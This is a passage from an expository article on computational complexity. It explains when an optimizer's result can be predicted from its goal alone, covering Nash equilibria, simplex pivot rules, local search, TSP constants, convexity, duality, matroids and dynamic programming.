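For some problems every instance has a solution, so predicting success takes no computation. One such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategy for each player in a game such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. The strategies may be random, as in the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose each option a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium.

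Finding a Nash equilibrium is probably hard. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that, even for two players, the task is complete for a class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, we are given one end of a path through an exponentially large network and must find any other end of a path. Another end must exist, but following the path step by step can take exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

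The n + 1 questions that solved SAT don't help here, because the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. We would have to ask narrower questions, such as whether there is an equilibrium in which the first player sometimes uses a particular option. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that several questions of this sort are NP-hard, including whether some equilibrium gives the players at least a given payoff. So we can know that an agent will find an equilibrium without being able to work out how good it could be for the players.

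Hex has a similar guarantee. One player tries to connect the left and right sides of the board with a chain of their own cells, and the other tries to connect the top and bottom. A full board always contains exactly one such chain, so the game can't end in a draw. On an empty board with equal sides, the first player can always force a win, by an argument known as strategy stealing:

1. Since there are no draws and the game must end, one of the players has a winning strategy.
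2. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then fill any cell, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy, with the board reflected so that the sides match.
3. If the strategy calls for a cell that the first player has already filled, they fill any other empty cell instead. An extra cell never hurts its owner in Hex.
4. The first player would therefore win too. Both players can't win, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

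The argument gives us no good move, not even the first. We could choose moves by working out who would win if we filled each empty cell, just as we can solve SAT by fixing variables one at a time. But the guarantee applies only to the empty board, and deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete. The guarantee also assumes that the first player can find the winning moves. In everyday forecasts, as with Deep Blue, we rely on evidence about the players instead.

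### The length of a tour through random stops

A score can also be predictable because it hardly varies from one instance to another. In 1959 Jillian Beardwood, John Halton and John Hammersley proved this for the shortest tour through n stops placed independently and uniformly at random in a square of area A, with straight-line distances. As n grows, the tour's length divided by √(nA) approaches a constant β with probability 1.

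The exact value of β is unknown. Numerical studies estimate it at about 0.7124, and *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant* (Dong and Cao, 2026) narrowed the proven range to between 0.6421 and 0.8810.

For 1,000 random stops in 100 square kilometres, √(nA) is about 316 kilometres, so the formula β√(nA) gives a tour of about 225 kilometres. This is slightly too short, because stops near the edge of the square have neighbours on fewer sides and need longer links. The University of Waterloo's *Data for TSP Constant* gives the average length of the shortest tour for up to 1,000 stops, using 10,000 random maps of each size. The curve fitted to these averages replaces β with 0.712029 + 0.58816/√n + 0.568922/n. This is 0.7312 for 1,000 stops, which raises the forecast to about 231 kilometres.

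Route lengths on individual maps stay close to the average. On maps whose opposite edges are joined, so that no stop is near an edge, the University of Waterloo reports a standard deviation of 0.8% of the average length for 1,000 stops, or less than 2 kilometres in 225. For 20 stops it is 6%, so the formula predicts the van's round less accurately. The forecast also depends on how the stops are distributed. If the 1,000 stops were scattered evenly over one half of the area, the formula would give 159 kilometres instead of 225.

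The simplest lower bound shows why the length is so stable. Every stop on a tour has two links, whose combined length is at least the sum of the distances to its two nearest neighbours. Each link belongs to two stops, so the tour is at least half the sum of these distances over all stops. For random stops, the nearest neighbour is on average 1/2 × √(A/n) away and the second-nearest 3/4 × √(A/n). Half of the total for n stops is 5/8 × √(nA), which gives β ≥ 0.625, the lower bound from 1959. The sum has many small terms that depend mainly on nearby stops, so unusually long and short ones tend to cancel out. Dong and Cao start from the same 5/8 and add a correction for clusters of three to five stops, which a tour often can't pass through using links as short as this bound assumes.

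For a particular map, we can predict the length of the shortest tour more accurately, still without finding a tour, by using the linear program described earlier, which lets the salesman take fractions of roads. One version, the subtour relaxation, can be solved in polynomial time and gives a lower bound on the length of every tour. On the maps with joined edges and 1,000 stops, the shortest tour was on average 0.62% longer than this bound, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. If we add 0.62% to the bound, our forecast for a 225-kilometre tour will typically be wrong by a few hundred metres.

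These figures are for random maps and can be badly wrong for maps designed to be difficult. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) describes a family of maps whose shortest tour approaches 4/3 of the subtour bound. From runs on maps with up to 200 stops, the paper estimates that Concorde would need 3 × 10²² years for one with 1,000. By comparison, the slowest map of up to 1,000 stops in TSPLIB, a standard collection of test maps, took 129.2 seconds. The estimate is a long extrapolation, but it suggests how unrepresentative random maps can be.

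Even on such maps, polynomial-time methods can in theory approximate the length of the shortest tour. In 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods that produce a tour within any chosen margin, such as 1%, of the shortest. They work for every set of points on a plane with straight-line distances. The length of the resulting tour estimates the shortest length to within the chosen margin, though the tour may visit the stops in a very different order from the shortest one.

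### Scores that are hard even to estimate

If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, estimating the length becomes hard too. Suppose a network has 20 stops and some of its roads are closed, and we give every open road a length of 1 kilometre and every closed road a length of a million. If there is a round trip on open roads that visits each stop once, the shortest tour is 20 kilometres long. Otherwise it is more than a million. We could therefore use an estimate that is right to within a factor of two to decide whether such a round trip exists, which is an NP-hard problem for networks in general.

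Most NP-hardness proofs don't produce such a large difference between good and bad scores. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, explains that the standard way of converting an NP question into a SAT formula produces formulas where it is easy to satisfy all but one clause. If the formula has 10,000 clauses, the best score is either 10,000 or 9,999. Telling these apart is NP-hard, but a forecast of 10,000 is off by at most one clause.

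The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, made it possible to widen the gap. PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof, a proof written so that a checker who reads a few randomly chosen symbols has a fixed chance of catching an error. We can write each possible check as a few clauses whose variables are the symbols of the proof. If the statement is true, some proof passes every check, so some assignment satisfies every clause. If it is false, every proof fails at least a fixed share of the checks, so every assignment leaves at least a fixed share of the clauses unsatisfied.

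The possible size of the gap depends on what is easy to achieve. Suppose every clause in a formula has exactly three different variables. A random assignment fails each clause with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and some assignment must do at least that well. With 1,000 clauses, we know without any search that the best score is between 875 and 1,000.

A program can find an assignment that scores at least 7/8 by fixing one variable at a time, as in the four questions to F. For each value of the variable, it calculates how many clauses would hold on average if the remaining variables were random, and keeps the value with the higher average. The earlier three-variable formula has two variables per clause, so its average starts at 2.25 out of 3. Both values of x leave it at 2.25. If we choose true, setting y to false raises the average to 2.5, and setting z to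 true raises it to 3. The method happens to satisfy all three clauses here, but it only guarantees a score at least as high as the starting average.

In *Some optimal inapproximability results*, Håstad (2002) proved that for any ε above zero, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of them. Unless P equals NP, then, no fast method can reliably estimate the maximum number of satisfiable clauses within a factor smaller than 8/7. Earlier proofs had ruled out only more precise estimates. The first to give an explicit number excluded estimates within a factor of 94/93, and the best before Håstad's excluded those within about 80/77. He also pointed out that his results apply to programs that output only the number of clauses that can be satisfied, without an assignment, so the worst-case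 limit holds even when the task is only to predict that number.

The size of the largest clique is harder to predict, because even estimating it within a factor of two is NP-hard. Trevisan states this for the equivalent problem of finding the largest group in which no two people know each other.

Håstad's result for equations is more surprising. Each equation fixes whether the sum of exactly three variables is odd or even, the same kind of constraint that Valiant and Vazirani used. Gaussian elimination quickly finds an assignment that satisfies every equation if one exists, so it is easy to predict whether a perfect score is possible. But it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations from those in which none satisfies more than 51%, and the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 50.

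These results concern the best possible score, which a real optimizer may not reach. If P and NP differ, then for every fast optimizer there are systems where it satisfies at most 51% of the equations, even though 99% can be satisfied. For those systems, a forecast that about half the equations will be satisfied would be nearly right for the optimizer, but far below the best possible score.

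## Predicting which solution a particular algorithm will reach

Many optimizers start from some solution, make small improvements, and stop at a local optimum. Predicting which local optimum a particular optimizer will reach can be much harder than finding some local optimum, or even a best solution. It can be hard even for someone who has the optimizer's code.

### One landscape with two stopping points

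Suppose an optimizer sets three bits, can flip one bit at a time, and wants the highest value in this table:

| Bits | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Steepest ascent is a pivot rule that always makes the flip that gains the most. From 000, the three possible flips lead to values of 3, 2 and 1, so it moves to 100. Every flip from there leads to a lower value (0, 1 or 2), so it stops with a value of 3.

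Another rule tries the bits from last to first and makes the first flip that raises the value. From 000 it flips the last bit and reaches 001, with a value of 1. Flipping the last bit back would lower the value, so it tries the middle bit and reaches 011, with a value of 5. The neighbours of 011 have values of 2, 1 and 4, so it stops there.

Both optimizers have the same goal and the same starting point. Someone who assumes that the optimizer finds the best solution will predict 011, which is right for the second rule and wrong for steepest ascent. Someone who knows only that it stops at a local optimum can narrow the eight possibilities to 100 and 011, but needs the pivot rule to choose between them. Given the rule, tracing the path through a table of eight entries takes a few seconds. With 100 bits, the table would be far too long to write out, and the path could be extremely long.

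### Finding any local optimum

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, defined PLS (polynomial-time local search), a complexity class for problems of this kind. A problem belongs to PLS if it has three polynomial-time procedures. The first produces a starting solution, and the second computes the value of any solution. The third takes a solution and either returns a better neighbour or reports that there is none. The task is to find any local optimum. At least one always exists, because the number of solutions is finite and every step strictly improves the value.

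The three-bit landscape is a tiny instance of a PLS problem that Johnson and colleagues called FLIP. In FLIP, a circuit of logic gates computes the value from the input bits, so a short description can define an enormous table. They proved that FLIP is PLS-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for finding local optima in every PLS problem. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

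Still, finding a local optimum is probably easier than solving an NP-hard problem. Suppose a fast program could solve SAT with the help of a subroutine that finds local optima. For a formula with no solution, we could write down every answer the subroutine gave. Anyone could then check that each answer was a local optimum, rerun the rest of the program, and get the same "no". Every "no" answer to an NP question would therefore have a short proof, which most researchers think is false.

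Local optima also seem easy to find in practice. In every study Johnson and colleagues knew of, local search reached one from arbitrary starting points in reasonable time.

### Naming the local optimum that a program reaches

Johnson and colleagues also defined the standard algorithm problem, which is to find the local optimum where an algorithm stops, given an instance, a starting solution and a fixed rule for choosing the next improvement. They gave a short proof that this problem can be NP-hard even when finding some local optimum is trivial.

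The proof turns SAT into a local search problem. We read each assignment of n variables as a binary number between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. The cost of an assignment is 0 if it satisfies the formula, and otherwise it is the number itself. Each number s > 0 has one neighbour, s − 1. The search starts at the largest number and moves to the neighbour if that lowers the cost. It therefore counts down until it reaches a satisfying assignment or 0, where it stops because the cost can't go below 0.

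For the earlier formula, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), the search counts down from 111 to 110 and then to 101, where it stops because 101 is a solution. If the formula had no solution, the search would count down to 000. We can assume that 000 isn't itself a solution, because that is easy to check first. Anyone who can predict the stopping point can therefore tell whether a formula has a solution. But someone who needs only a local optimum can always answer 000, which is a local optimum for every formula because it has no neighbours.

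The standard algorithm problem is always in PSPACE, because a program can follow the search step by step and store only the current solution, even if the path is exponentially long. In *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, Ganian, Hoang and colleagues list several cases that are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem in PSPACE. They cite, among other papers, Christos Papadimitriou's 1992 analysis of the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, which improves a delivery tour by exchanging chains of road links. Johnson and colleagues described that heuristic as the most successful known for the travelling salesman problem.

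The prediction problem is also well defined only if we know exactly which version of a program the agent runs. The Kernighan–Lin algorithm divides a network into two equal halves and tries to minimize the total weight of the links between them. Johnson and colleagues proved that finding the division it reaches from a given start is NP-hard. They also noted that the original paper on the algorithm doesn't specify a starting division or say how to choose between equally good improvements, so implementations differ on both.

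### Where the simplex method stops

The agent's goal in the SAT countdown was related to an NP-hard problem, but a result about linear programming shows that an algorithm's path can be hard to predict even when its goal is easy to achieve.

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Polynomial-time methods for this have existed since 1979, but the older simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, is still in wide use. The solutions that respect all the limits form a many-sided shape, and if there is a best solution, some corner of the shape attains it. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, increasing the weighted sum each time, until no neighbour is better. The corner where it stops is always a global optimum.

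The pivot rule can make an enormous difference to the route. Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014), in *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, describe a slightly distorted cube that Victor Klee and George Minty introduced in 1972. With three variables, one version of it is:

- x₃ lies between 0 and 1;
- x₂ lies between x₃/10 and 1 − x₃/10;
- x₁ lies between x₂/10 and 1 − x₂/10;
- the goal is to make x₁ as large as possible.

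The eight corners have x₁ equal to 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.99 and 1, and each corner is a neighbour of the next one in this list. A rule that always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight, while a rule that takes the largest goes from the first to the last in one step. With 50 variables, the first rule takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ steps and the second still takes one. Both rules stop at the same corner, so someone who only wants to know where the method stops can ignore the pivot rule and solve the linear program by any fast method.

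Dantzig's own rule is to increase the variable that raises the objective fastest per unit of increase. At each corner, the variables that are allowed to be above zero form the basis, and each step brings one variable into the basis and removes another. Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, proved two theorems about this rule:

- Given a linear program, a starting corner and a variable, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the variable is in the basis of the optimal solution that the rule finds.
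- It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether the rule will ever bring a particular variable into the basis.

Both theorems hold for any tie-breaking rule. The first requires a linear program with several optimal solutions, which Fearnley and Savani acknowledge as a potential criticism. If there is only one optimal solution, the question is easy, because we can find that solution in polynomial time and look at it. The second theorem doesn't require several optimal solutions.

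Goal-based prediction therefore works well when the best solution is unique, even if the agent would take an exponential number of steps to reach it. When several solutions tie, as with the 262,144 equally short delivery orders on a straight road, knowing the goal isn't enough to predict which one the agent will choose. The agent's code determines the choice, but predicting it from the code can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

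### How the simplex method can carry out a computation

Fearnley and Savani proved their theorems by building linear programs in which Dantzig's rule simulates a computer. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are easier to design than linear programs. In each state of a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action. Each action gives a reward and has a fixed probability of leading to each state. A policy specifies one action for every state, and the value of a state is the expected total reward from starting there and following the policy.

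Policy iteration improves a policy one action at a time. For each unused action, it calculates the action's appeal, which is how much the agent would gain by taking that action once and then returning to the current policy. Suppose a state is worth 10 under the current policy, and another action there gives a reward of 2 and leads with equal probability to states worth 20 and 4. That action's appeal is 2 + 12 − 10 = 4. In this setting, Dantzig's rule switches to the action with the highest appeal, recalculates all the values, and repeats until no action has positive appeal.

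This kind of policy iteration is the simplex method in another form. Disser, Loho and colleagues set out the correspondence for a broad class of Markov decision processes in *Lower Bounds for Ranking-Based Pivot Rules*. Each action matches a variable, each policy matches a corner, and the appeal of an action equals the rate of improvement that Dantzig's rule compares. So if we can make policy iteration compute something, we can make the simplex method compute it too.

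The computation that Fearnley and Savani chose is to take a circuit that turns n bits into n new bits, apply it 2ⁿ times, and report one bit of the result. This is PSPACE-complete, because one application of the circuit can simulate one step of any machine with a limited memory. The construction has five main parts:

1. Each logic gate has a state whose value is high if the gate is true and low if it is false. An OR gate is simple to build, because the agent switches to whichever of the two inputs is worth more.
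2. A NOT gate has to turn a low value into a high one. Its switch has an appeal of 4 if the input is false and only 1 if the input is true. While the circuit is computing, there is always some other switch with an appeal above 1, so the rule switches the NOT gate only when its input is false.
3. To control the order of the switches, some actions succeed only with probability p and otherwise leave the agent where it was. An agent that always chooses such an action will eventually succeed, so the action is as valuable as a reliable one. But its appeal is p times smaller. If success would gain 50 and p is 1/100, the appeal is only 0.5, and Dantzig's rule makes every switch with a higher appeal first.
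4. A further set of states works as a clock. It has two output states, and which of them is worth more alternates over 2ⁿ phases. There are two copies of the circuit. In each phase, one copy computes and the other copies its result, and then they exchange roles.
5. After the last phase, a very large reward becomes attractive and makes the two actions that stored the chosen bit equally good. Dantzig's rule then has no reason to change between them, so the final policy still contains the bit.

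The last part explains why the first theorem needs ties. Both settings of the bit are optimal, and the rule's history determines which one remains.

Fearnley and Savani point out that the algorithm's exponentially long paths can carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. This makes the algorithm look clever, although people usually take an example that needs exponentially many steps as a sign that an algorithm is stupid. The algorithm's rule fits in one sentence, so a simple program can still be very hard to predict.

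Fearnley and Savani's proof applies to Dantzig's rule and leaves other rules open, including steepest edge, the most commonly used in practice. Disser and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a pivot rule that always lets the simplex method finish in a polynomial number of steps. They also proved that with any of a family of simple rules, including Dantzig's, the method needs more than polynomially many steps on some linear programs. These linear programs were designed to make the simplex method slow, and it generally performs well in practice.

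### A pivot rule whose path is easy to predict

The simplex method can take a long path that is still easy to predict. Adler and colleagues asked, for each pivot rule, how hard it is to decide whether the method will visit a given corner, which they called the path problem.

They first built an artificial rule for which the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete. It runs on a distorted cube with 2n variables, where each corner corresponds to 2n bits. The first n bits are a counter, and the last n store the memory of a computation. The simplex method must raise the objective at every step. When a bit flip needed by the computation would lower the objective, the rule first advances the counter by one, so that the flip raises it instead. For example, on the cube with three variables, where the objective is x₁, flipping the last bit raises x₁ from 0 to 0.01 when the first bit is 0 (000 to 001),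 but lowers it from 1 to 0.99 when the first bit is 1 (100 to 101).

By contrast, the classical shadow-vertex rule, which Dantzig also described, begins with an artificial problem for which the starting corner is optimal. It gradually changes this into the real problem, moving to whichever corner is currently the best. In general it changes both the objective and the limits, but a two-variable example with fixed limits shows the idea.

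Suppose the allowed region is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0). We want to maximize the first coordinate, and we start at (0, 4), which maximizes the second. The mixed objective is λ times the first coordinate plus (1 − λ) times the second, and λ rises from 0 to 1. The corner (0, 4) scores 4 − 4λ, (3, 3) always scores 3, and (4, 0) scores 4λ. So (0, 4) is the best corner until λ reaches 1/4, then (3, 3) is best until λ reaches 3/4, and then (4, 0) is.

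We can tell whether the rule will visit (3, 3) without following the path, by checking whether some λ between 0 and 1 makes 3 at least as large as both 4 − 4λ and 4λ. Any λ between 1/4 and 3/4 does. The corner (0, 0) scores 0 for every λ, so the rule never visits it. Adler and colleagues proved that the same test works in general. The test is a list of inequalities in one unknown, λ, so it is quick even on the linear programs where the path has exponentially many steps. We can also jump to the middle of the path by setting λ to 1/2 and solving the resulting linear program directly.

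This also helped mathematicians in the early 1980s who wanted to prove that the simplex method is fast on average. For most rules, they couldn't tell which corners the path would include. Adler and colleagues recall that progress came once Karl Heinz Borgwardt and Stephen Smale turned to the shadow-vertex rule.

### Following a path to an equilibrium

A game can have several Nash equilibria. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. We can't predict which one will occur from the drivers' goals alone.

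Finding an equilibrium is as hard as the PPAD problem of starting at one end of a path in a huge network and finding any other end, even one on a different path. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) describes Papadimitriou's proof that finding the other end of the same path is PSPACE-complete. We can easily check that a point is the end of some path, but we know of no quick way to check that it is on the path we started from.

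The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following such a path. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to compute any of the equilibria that this algorithm could find. The algorithm has several possible starting choices, and the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the predictor may pick the most convenient one.

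Goldberg and colleagues proved the same for homotopy methods. These start with a game whose equilibrium is obvious, gradually change its payoffs into those of the real game, and track how the equilibrium moves. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used such a method to select one plausible equilibrium when a game has several. Their theory can therefore remove the ambiguity in the players' goals, but finding the equilibrium it selects is PSPACE-complete.

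### Gradient descent

Where gradient descent, the basis of the methods that train neural networks, ends up can also depend on its step size. Gradient descent repeatedly moves in the direction in which a function falls fastest. For example, the function (x² − 1)² has its lowest value, 0, at both x = 1 and x = −1, and its slope at x = 2 is 24. Starting from x = 2 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves by 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 to x = 1.76 and then continues down to 1. With a step size of 0.1, it moves by 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 to x = −0.4 and ends up at −1.

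*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2023), by John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani, proves that the search problems that gradient descent can solve on a bounded region are exactly those that belong to both PPAD and PLS. Finding a point where gradient descent would approximately stop is complete for this class even when the function has only two variables. As with local search on bits, these results are about finding any stopping point, and predicting which one a particular run reaches from a given start with a given step size is a separate question.

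### When every path is short, and when every path is long

The hardness results above rely on paths with exponentially many steps. If an agent always stops soon, a predictor who has the code can simulate it with little computation. Ganian and colleagues (2026) studied a broad family of local search problems in which each step exchanges at most a fixed number of items. They found that if the items have only a few distinct weights, local search stops after a manageable number of steps under every pivot rule.

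Suppose a van's tour has 1,000 links and every possible link costs 7, 1,000 or 1,000,000. At each step, the van's software replaces two links with two others that cost less in total. Whether a replacement is an improvement depends only on the order of the possible pair costs, and changing the three link costs to 1, 2 and 4 preserves that order. For example, a link costing 7 and a link costing 1,000,000 together cost more than two links costing 1,000, and under the new costs the totals are 5 and 4. The software therefore follows the same path under both sets of costs. Under the new costs, every tour costs between 1,000 and 4,000 and each improvement saves at least 1, so the software must stop within 3,000 steps, whichever improvements it chooses.

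Ganian and colleagues use a theorem of András Frank and Éva Tardos to bound the number of steps to a local optimum for any set of weights. The bound grows quickly with the number of distinct weights and the size of the exchanges, but only polynomially with the size of the instance. A predictor who has the code can therefore run it to the end, and finding a local optimum is also tractable for anyone else.

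When there are many different weights, some problems have infinitely many combinations of an instance and a starting solution from which every sequence of improvements to a local optimum takes exponentially many steps. No pivot rule can avoid this, even if P equals NP. Ganian and colleagues proved it for choosing the group of people with the highest total weight in which no two know each other, where each step adds or removes at most three people in total. Earlier work had proved it for delivery tours, with steps that exchange up to k links, including k = 5.

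Finding the right steps can be hard even if a local optimum is nearby. Ganian and colleagues showed this by attaching a puzzle to one of these exponentially long searches. The puzzle is to pick one person from each of k groups so that no two of them know each other. A search that picks such people reaches a local optimum within k − 1 steps, but any other sequence of improvements eventually leads into the long search. A method that always reached a local optimum quickly when one was k steps away would therefore solve the puzzle, which researchers believe becomes impractical even for moderate k. This difficulty arises in designing a pivot rule, but not in predicting an agent whose rule is already fixed, because the predictor has no steps to choose.

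### What a predictor gains from having the code

A predictor who has the code, the starting solution and the way the program breaks ties can always simulate the agent, using about as much computation as the agent does. The PSPACE results are consistent with this. Unless P equals PSPACE, they rule out a polynomial-time prediction method that works on every instance, but only for agents that sometimes run for more than polynomially many steps.

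An agent that would need 10³⁰ steps to reach its local optimum will never get there, so in practice nobody needs to predict where it would stop. Someone will interrupt it after, say, an hour and use the best solution it has found. That solution is the useful thing to predict, and running the same code for an hour on a similar computer will find it. Predicting it sooner requires a faster computer or some structure in the path, such as the mixed objectives of the shadow-vertex rule.

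Johnson and colleagues studied local search for dividing a network into two equal halves by swapping one pair of nodes at a time. If the weights are small whole numbers, the search finishes in polynomial time. They showed that finding even one local optimum is then as hard as every other problem in P, and concluded that there is essentially no better way to find one than to run the algorithm. Researchers generally expect that splitting such problems among many processors can't speed them up much, because each step depends on the ones before it.

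## Problems whose structure makes the goal enough

For some problems, a predictor can quickly work out the outcome from the goal and the situation, whatever code the agent runs. The structure of these problems lets the predictor rule out enormous numbers of outcomes at once. A small change to the goal may destroy that structure.

### Convex problems

An optimizer that makes small improvements can stop at different local optima depending on where it starts. In a convex problem, all local optima are equally good. A minimization problem is convex if the straight line between any two allowed solutions stays inside the allowed region, and the objective along that line never exceeds the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends.

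eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* proves that any local optimum of such a problem is a global one. Suppose x is a local optimum and some other solution y costs less. If we move 1% of the way from x to y, the cost falls by at least 1% of the difference between them. The same is true of a millionth of the way, so there are better solutions as close to x as we like, and x was not a local optimum after all.

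Boyd and Vandenberghe use investing, a common example, to introduce their subject in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose an investor divides money between two uncorrelated assets whose returns have variances of 1 and 4, and wants the lowest total variance. With a share w in the first asset, the variance is w² + 4(1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 0.8. Optimizers that start with 10% and 100% in the first asset both end up at 80%, provided their steps are small enough to settle. The function (x² − 1)² from the gradient descent example isn't convex, which is why different runs could end at different lowest points.

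Convexity doesn't guarantee a fast method, because for some convex regions it is hard even to tell whether a point lies inside. Linear programs, which are convex, don't have this problem.

### Linear programs and their duals

A baker has 10 hours of oven time and 16 kilograms of flour. A batch of bread takes one hour and 2 kilograms and earns €5, while a batch of biscuits takes one hour and 1 kilogram and earns €4. If x is the number of batches of bread and y the number of batches of biscuits, the baker wants to maximize 5x + 4y subject to

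- x + y ≤ 10 (oven time);
- 2x + y ≤ 16 (flour);
- neither x nor y is negative.

The allowed region has corners at (0, 0), (8, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 10), where earnings are €0, €40, €46 and €40. We therefore expect six batches of bread and four of biscuits.

We can check this without looking at the other corners. Multiplying the first limit by 3 and adding the second gives 5x + 4y ≤ 46, so no plan can earn more than €46. The multipliers 3 and 1 solve a second linear program, called the dual, whose solution gives the lowest ceiling on earnings that we can prove this way. With multipliers a and b, the ceiling is 10a + 16b, and we need a + 2b ≥ 5 and a + b ≥ 4 so that the combined limit covers the earnings from both products.

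If a linear program has a best solution, its dual has one with the same value, and that dual solution is a short proof of optimality. Nobody knows how to give such a proof for every shortest delivery tour.

The multipliers also show that the best plan is unique. Since both are positive, a plan that earns €46 must use all the oven time and all the flour, and only (6, 4) uses both up. The multipliers are also the prices of extra oven time and flour. An eleventh oven hour is worth €3, because the best plan would then be five batches of bread and six of biscuits, earning €49.

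If biscuits and bread both earned €4 a batch, any plan with ten batches and at most six of bread would earn the maximum, €40, so the goal alone would not determine the plan. eCampusOntario also proves that the best solutions of a convex problem form a convex set, so any mixture of two best plans is a best plan too.

*Lagrange Duality* builds a similar ceiling for other problems by penalizing violations of each limit. If the problem isn't convex, the ceiling can stay above the best achievable score or, in minimization problems, the floor can stay below it. The subtour relaxation of the travelling salesman problem, described earlier, gives such a floor.

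Changing what counts as a solution can also turn a hard problem into a linear program. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator gives each player private advice, and no player gains by ignoring it. For the two drivers on the narrow road, the mediator could toss a coin and tell both to keep left or both to keep right. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of advice, and the condition that nobody gains by ignoring their advice can be written as linear inequalities in those probabilities.

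*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts these two cases and adds that the advantage can disappear in games that run over time. Finding a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for two players who take turns, if the advice may depend only on the current state of the game.

### Greedy choices that nobody has to revisit

Suppose four villages, A, B, C and D, need the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. The possible links cost 1 (A–B), 2 (B–C), 3 (A–C), 4 (C–D), 5 (B–D) and 10 (A–D). The greedy method considers the links from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one unless it closes a loop. It keeps A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those villages are already connected, and keeps C–D. The result is a minimum spanning tree with a total cost of 7.

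The method never has to undo a choice. Suppose the cheapest network left out A–B. Adding it would close a loop, and every other link in that loop must cost more than A–B. Removing one of them would keep everyone connected at a lower total cost, so the cheapest network must include A–B. The same reasoning applies to each later link the method keeps, if we treat villages already connected as a single village.

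When all the costs differ, there is only one cheapest tree, so the goal determines the outcome. A predictor needs to know only the order of the costs. If the three links to D cost 400, 500 and 1,000, the cheapest tree would be the same.

The structure that makes this work is called a matroid. It is a collection of allowed sets with two properties:

- Any part of an allowed set is also allowed.
- If one allowed set has more members than another, we can add some member of the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set.

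Sets of cables without loops have both properties. Richard Rado and Jack Edmonds showed that, among collections with the first property, matroids are exactly those for which the greedy method gives the best total for every choice of non-negative weights.

Round trips lack the second property. If a van visits the same four villages and the link costs are distances, the greedy method again takes A–B, B–C and C–D, but then the van has to return along A–D, for a total of 17. The shortest round trip is A–B–D–C–A, which has length 13. It has four links and the greedy path has three, but neither of the links missing from the path, B–D and A–C, can be added to it, because a village would then have three links. To get the shortest trip, the van has to give up B–C, even though that was the shortest link available when the method chose it.

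### Dynamic programming for a commuter and a van

A commuter who wants the fastest route to work has an enormous number of possible routes, but a phone finds the best one almost at once. If the fastest way from home to a certain bridge takes 12 minutes, the phone can ignore every slower way of reaching the bridge, because the rest of the journey doesn't depend on how the commuter got there. It therefore needs to store only one number for each junction, the fastest time from home.

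Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method uses this by settling the junctions in order of their travel time from home. On a map with a million junctions and three million roads, it takes very roughly 60 million basic steps, which is well under a second on an ordinary computer. Dynamic programming suits problems that we can solve by storing the best answers to smaller, overlapping problems.

The exact method that Bellman, Held and Karp found for delivery tours, often called the Held–Karp method, applies the same idea to the van. The best way to continue depends on where the van is and which addresses it has already served. So for each set of addresses and each possible last address in that set, the method stores the length of the shortest path from the depot that serves them all and ends at that last address. A van that has served A, B and C and is now at C came by A–B–C or B–A–C, and the method keeps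 only the shorter path.

For 20 addresses including the depot, there are about 5 million combinations of a set of visited addresses and a last address. Each requires comparing up to 18 ways of reaching that last address, so the total stays within the earlier estimate of 400 million steps. The routes of both the commuter and this van are therefore easy to predict, apart from ties and unexpected traffic.

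One more junction on the commuter's map adds one entry to the table, but one more address for the van more than doubles the table's size. With 40 addresses, it has about 10¹³ entries. Dynamic programming can predict the result with little computation when the past affects the future only through a small amount of information, such as the commuter's current junction.

### Which kinds of constraint are easy

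Problems that ask whether a set of constraints can be satisfied divide sharply into easy and hard ones. A constraint language is a fixed list of the kinds of constraint that an instance may use, such as clauses with at most two variables. Thomas Schaefer showed in 1978 that when variables have two possible values, every such language gives a problem that is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete (recounted in Bulatov 2020, *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs simplified*).

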